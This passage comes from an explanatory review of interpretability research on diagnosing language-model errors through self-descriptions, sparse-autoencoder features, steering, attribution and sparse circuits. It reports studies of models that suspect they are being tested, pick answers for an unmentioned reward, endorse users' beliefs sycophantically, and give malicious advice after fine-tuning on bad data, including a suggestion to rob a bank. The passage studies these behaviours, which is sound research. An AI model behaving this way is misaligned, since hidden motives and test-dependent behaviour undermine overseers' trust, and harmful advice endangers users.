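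They tested these rules only on claims about the text, because claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against the text. They recommend confirming claims about reasoning with an independent method, such as an attribution graph, steering or a search of the training data.

The independent method may support only a weaker claim than the description makes. Some descriptions stated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Such statements became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a feature for artificial-looking prompts could respond in the same way. The changes support the claim that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but they don't show that it believes it is being tested.

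### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainer models on the results of other interpretability methods. They compared an explainer that was a copy of the model under study with one from another model family.

| What the explainer predicted | Ground truth | Same model | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
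| What activates an SAE feature | Labels from Neuronpedia | 76.2 | 70.3 |
| The output after activation patching | The patched model's output | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| The answer after removal of a hint | The model's answer without the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% |

In the first row, a language model scored similarity out of 100 for features of Llama 3.1 8B. The other rows are counts of exact matches for Qwen3 8B. In all three tasks, the copy explained the model better than the explainer from another family did.

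Many of the apparent failures in the first task came from problems with the evaluation rather than mistakes by the explainer. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed 43.5% of them to poor reference labels and 11% to errors by the judge. Another 18% concerned features that were almost never active, and about 27% were ordinary mistakes by the explainer. In one case, the reference label described computational terms, while the explainer correctly described phrases such as "rather than". The analysis covers only zero scores, but a high score could also be misleading if the explainer had learned to reproduce a poor label.

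The patching task is the most relevant to causes because its ground truth is the result of an intervention. However, an explainer that never saw the patched activation still scored 59.9%, compared with 64.0% for one that did. Most of the success on this task therefore came from patterns in the prompt and the position of the edit, so an explainer can learn to predict the results of interventions without reading much from the activation.

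### What an activation contains and what it causes

A description states at best what an activation contains. In the bus-timetable case, it might correctly report that the question is about Sunday, even though the model then answers with Saturday's time. Testing whether the information about Sunday influenced the answer requires an intervention.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions help identify causes in practice. They collected unexpected behaviours, mostly from real user prompts, then edited the prompts and sampled new responses. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30.

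Another model then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or SAE features than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit changed. But for edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases. The test covered only causes in the prompt, so the tools could still help to locate a cause inside the model.

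### Editing a description and feeding it back

The reconstructor can turn an edited description into a vector, which makes one kind of intervention easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this to change the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse". They also tried it on an error that seemed to be motivated by a reward. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

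Descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula stated that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the model's activation at that token:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{original}})$$

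They averaged the difference over five descriptions to reduce noise. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. This is better evidence than the rhyme example, where the edited description contained the word "mouse" and could simply have made that word more likely. Here the edit concerned only the reward, so later layers must have used that information to choose a number.

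Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had read in the prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the model can use such information at that token, but not that the original description correctly captured a belief. A random vector is a weak control for this possibility because it carries no competing instruction. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

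Steering is also a weaker test than replacement. In the rhyme experiment, replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. For the reward case, a more direct test would be to copy the activation from a prompt that actually penalises even numbers and measure how many answers become odd.

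## Does fixing or predicting an error confirm the explanation?

If an explanation of an error is right, acting on it should change the error. How much a successful repair or prediction proves depends on how likely the same result would be if the explanation were wrong:

$$\text{strength of evidence} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{explanation true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{explanation false})}$$

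Suppose a model gives 22:15 as the time of Sunday's last bus, and a researcher blames an overactive "Saturday" feature. Raising the logit of "18" corrects the answer, but it would do so whatever the cause, so the ratio is close to 1. Returning the feature to its usual value for a Sunday question is a better test. The evidence is stronger still if this corrects only the answers where the feature was unusually active and doesn't affect errors on timetables that lost their spacing, because a patch that worked for an unrelated reason would be unlikely to separate the errors this way.

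The explanation also implies that the model will make errors nobody has seen yet. If a user mentions having travelled on Saturday, the feature should become more active, and the model should misread a timetable it would otherwise read correctly. If the model normally misreads 5% of timetables but fails on 16 of 20 that the researcher used the explanation to choose in advance, the prediction did much better than chance, since 20 random timetables would include about one failure. But if the model normally misread 80% of timetables, 16 failures would be no better than chance.

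An explanation can predict errors well by using a correlation, without identifying their cause. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small would predict failures on new sentences about keys, even though removing it fixed none of the failures. A correct prediction is better evidence for a mechanism when the new cases differ from those that led to the explanation.

### Features behind misaligned answers

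Editing features rarely corrected wrong multiple-choice answers, but OpenAI has had more success with a different kind of fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field. The model then gave malicious answers on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. A grading model checked answers to 44 prompts against a written rubric, looking for intent to harm or control people, or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts.

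Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find the ones involved. They compared each feature's average activity on the 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one across the training sets compared.

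This is good evidence of control, since steering worked in both directions and in several models. But Wang and colleagues steered at every token, and as strongly as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Such steering can work even when a feature's natural values have little effect, as with the features for unknown names in Gemma. A more direct test would set the feature in the fine-tuned model to its value in the original model on the same text, and measure how much of the misalignment disappears.

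The toxic persona also can't explain all of the misbehaviour. Steering with it increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the models scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore gave an early warning about the type of training data, but it did not predict a failure of the models trained on 5% bad data. It would be more informative to train many models on the same share of bad data and see whether the feature's activity predicts which of them become misaligned.

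Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a model could grade it reliably, and they compared a model before and after a short period of narrow training.

### Choosing features by their estimated effect

The features whose activity changes most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to an answer. They collected prompts to which a model sometimes gave a bad answer and sometimes an acceptable one. For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the attribution is

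$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is larger when the answer is less probable, and the formula estimates how much mean ablation of the feature's direction would raise it. The researchers average it over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the result for the acceptable answer from the result for the bad one.

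Suppose the activation along one feature's direction is 5 and its average is 1. If the gradient is −0.2 for the bad answer and 0.1 for the acceptable one, the attributions are 0.8 and −0.4, a difference of 1.2. A second feature has an activation of 11, an average of 1, and a gradient of −0.01 for both answers. Its attribution is 0.1 for both, so the difference is 0. The second feature is further from its average, but only the first favours the bad answer.

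Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment, and on 148 pairs from a model that sometimes inappropriately endorsed a simulated user's beliefs. Each time, they steered with the top 100 features by attribution and compared them with the top 100 by difference in activity between the faulty model and a sound one. More of the features chosen by attribution could increase or reduce the bad behaviour than of those chosen by activity, and their average effect was larger.

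This makes attribution the better way to find features for a repair. Its agreement with steering is weaker evidence about causes than it may seem, because both methods measure how the output responds to a change along the feature's direction. Both answers in a pair also follow the same prompt, so the activations on that prompt are identical. Attribution can therefore identify features that made bad answers more likely, but it can't explain why the model gave a bad answer on one attempt and an acceptable one on the next.

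The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it also had the largest effect, raising misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%. The feature may be a shared cause of the two faults. But the steered answers were aggressive and often used violent rhetoric, so steering strongly towards this style might produce both faults even if they normally have different causes.

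Researchers still choose features by their activity. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) takes the 200 features in each subject area whose activity rises most, after subtracting changes caused by ordinary training in that area. It then selects from these by hand, favouring features with labels about harmful content, deception or mockery. Selecting by label risks favouring the features whose labels sound most like causes.

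### Answers that go beyond their sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model answers from documents it is given. An error here is a claim that the documents contradict or don't support. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built RAGLens, a detector for these errors. It takes each SAE feature's highest activity in the answer, keeps the 1,000 features that carry the most information about errors, and adds up a separately fitted risk score for each.

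RAGLens detected unsupported answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90 on two datasets and two Llama 2 models, outperforming all the methods it was compared with. Its features also respond to how the answer relates to the source. In one example, a news report gave a date as January 1 without a year, and the model's summary added 2021. A feature for unsupported numbers was highly active on the added year. Its activity on the same summary fell sharply when Xiong and colleagues edited the report to say 2021, but stayed high when they edited it to say 2023.

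They then used the detector to repair answers. They told Llama 2 7B that its answer contained unsupported claims and asked it to revise the answer, with or without a list of the suspect passages. The table shows the share of answers that still contained unsupported claims, according to different judges.

| Judge | Original | Revised after a warning | Revised with passages listed |
|---|---|---|---|
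| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

The models judged all 450 answers, but the people judged only 45, so the people's result is a drop in faulty answers from 32 to 25. The improvement suggests that the detector finds useful passages, although a comparison with randomly chosen passages would help confirm this. The improvement is not evidence that the features caused the errors, because the repair consists of words in a prompt and does not change any feature.

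Xiong and colleagues also edited some features directly. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B predicts unsupported numbers and dates and activates just before them, for example on "of" in "at the age of". They set this feature to three values in two answers whose sources contained no age or release date.

| Text so far | Feature at −20 | Feature at 0 | Feature at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at the age of" | 30 | 25 | an unspecified age |
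| "scheduled to be released in" | 2016 | the future | an unspecified time frame |

If the feature drove the model to invent details, switching it off should have stopped the inventions and strengthening it should have produced more. With the feature set to 0, the model avoided inventing a date in the second answer but still invented an age in the first. Strengthening the feature stopped the inventions in both answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects an awareness that a detail may be unsupported. If so, it resembles the features that helped Llama 3.3 70B correct its off-topic answers.

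Another feature, in Llama 2 13B, usually becomes active only once the model is already writing a false opening time or rating. Xiong and colleagues strengthened it at the token before the error, and in one case the model then copied the hours from its source instead of inventing them. So a repair can work through a feature that normally becomes active too late to have caused the error. Xiong and colleagues conclude that editing features is not a general remedy, because many features become active during or after the error, at varying distances from it. They chose written feedback as their main repair method instead.

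### When a patch hides the cause

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability could go beyond patching by exposing the origin of a fault. Their best example is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts expert-defined concepts and then uses only those concepts to reach its answer, so the concepts must affect the answer. When experts corrected the concepts such a model had predicted from knee X-rays, its assessments of arthritis improved significantly. But correcting a concept for one patient doesn't explain why the model misread the X-ray, and it won't prevent the same misreading for the next patient.

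A patch may hide an error without removing its cause. Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they repaired a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 training steps, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% in the first copy and 0.5% in the second. By the end of training, though, the copy trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while training on the original subject does more to reverse the first round of training.

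A score on the original test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Testing for the narrow fault as well as the broad one did distinguish between them, and similar checks could help with edits to features. If subtracting the toxic persona direction removes the cause of emergent misalignment, the model should stay aligned on unfamiliar prompts, but if it only blocks one way of expressing the fault, the model should still misbehave in other ways.

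Lee and colleagues accept that many current repairs would fail such checks. Editing one feature often affects several behaviours, and the same edit may work on one input and fail on a similar one. They ask for a stable unit, predictable effects and a clear criterion for success. They also want explanations to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour, and judge that none of four common types of method, including SAEs and probes, yet meets all three standards. They regard prediction as the strongest test, and propose finding features whose directions are entangled and building test questions from them.

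### Predicting which combinations will fail

Isabelle Lee, that proposal's lead author, also worked on a test of it. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which pairs of concepts a model would fail to combine. They hypothesize that concepts with overlapping directions interfere with each other when both are active. In a simple form of this interference, the toy SAE from the beginning recovered "contradiction" and "city names" at only half their strength when they appeared together.

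For a question such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", they run the model on two simpler questions, one about who wrote *1984* and one about George Orwell's birth year. They take an activation vector from each and calculate an interference score, without running the combined question. For a set $S$ of vectors $a_i$, the score is

$$\text{CI} = \max_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S,\, j \neq i} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

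With only two vectors, the score is half their absolute cosine similarity. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.3, and a pair with a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.05. The method predicts that the first pair is more likely to fail. Lu and colleagues included only questions whose two parts the model could answer separately, so that missing knowledge would not account for the failures.

They measured success with PR-AUC, which is higher when a ranking puts real failures near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one has a score equal to the model's overall failure rate.

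| Model | Random ranking | Ranking by interference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.603 | 0.699 |

The method closes 23% to 41% of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one. This is useful for choosing test questions but leaves most of the variation between questions unexplained. For Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation between interference and correctness on individual questions was only −0.21.

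Lu and colleagues also tried to predict which facts a model would fail to recall in another language. They compared the activation for the English question with directions typical of text in the target language, so they didn't need to translate the question. The resulting ranking beat chance in all ten languages for Llama 3.2 3B. For two other models, it beat chance in 19 of 20 combinations of model and language, and 18 of those results were statistically significant. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5 14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly from Chinese text.

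The predictions depend partly on known failures. Lu and colleagues chose the layer by checking results on 10% of the combined questions. They also had to subtract the average activation of each broad group of questions. Without this step, the score for Llama 3.2 3B fell to 0.778, slightly worse than chance, and higher interference was associated with more correct answers. The expected relationship still held within each group, but differences between the groups hid it. For the first model, the researchers identified the groups by looking at plots, which leaves some room for choices that favour the hypothesis. They used an automatic method for the other models, so those results are more reassuring.

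Overlap might also just reflect how often concepts occur together in training data. Lu and colleagues tested this with small models trained from scratch on artificial commands such as "jump twice", for which they had all the training data. Interference predicted errors better than word frequency or co-occurrence in 11 of 13 settings. It still generally predicted errors among commands with the same number of concepts, so command length didn't explain the result.

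They then trained models on identical data with different random seeds and kept 75 of them. For each model, they compared how well its own interference scores and those of the other 74 predicted its errors. If a model's own scores were always the most accurate, they would rank 75th, counting from the worst. Their average rank was 42, compared with the 38 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, so most of what the scores predict seems to be shared by models trained on the same data.

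Lu and colleagues never changed the angle between two concepts to see whether accuracy changed. Concepts with overlapping directions may be hard to combine for another reason, such as similar meanings that also make them easy to confuse. A direct test would move one concept's vector away from the other's while the model answers the combined question, and compare the effect with that of an equally large move in an unrelated direction.

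### Predicting errors from a circuit

A more detailed explanation can predict both that a model will fail and which wrong answer it will give. OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore had few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

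One task was to close a list with one square bracket if it was flat, or two if it was nested. The researchers found that the model detects each opening bracket, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. This is a shortcut, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the depth of the list. The following invented figures, with a threshold of 0.15, show where the shortcut should fail.

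| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |

Both kinds of failure occurred. Gao and colleagues made the model close a flat list with two brackets by using a code comment with unmatched brackets, and close nested lists with only one by making the lists very long. The second error occurred in the complete model as well as in the isolated circuit, and it followed the fall in the unit that carries the average.

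These predictions are better evidence for a mechanism than a ranking of difficult questions would be. A general weakness with long or confusing text might explain some failures, but it wouldn't lead us to expect too many closing brackets after a stray bracket and too few after a long list. By contrast, most of the GPT-2 small circuits reproduced the model's correct answers but few of its errors. An explanation of correct answers can also account for errors if it includes the shortcut that produces them. However, Gao and colleagues built these inputs to trigger the shortcut, so the test doesn't show how many of the model's ordinary bracket errors the shortcut causes.

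It is also unclear how widely the approach can be applied. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. Even the bracket circuit took about a day of a researcher's work and some manual simplification. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so they may use the same shortcut. But many ways of counting brackets could fail on long lists, so the comment with stray brackets would be a more specific test.
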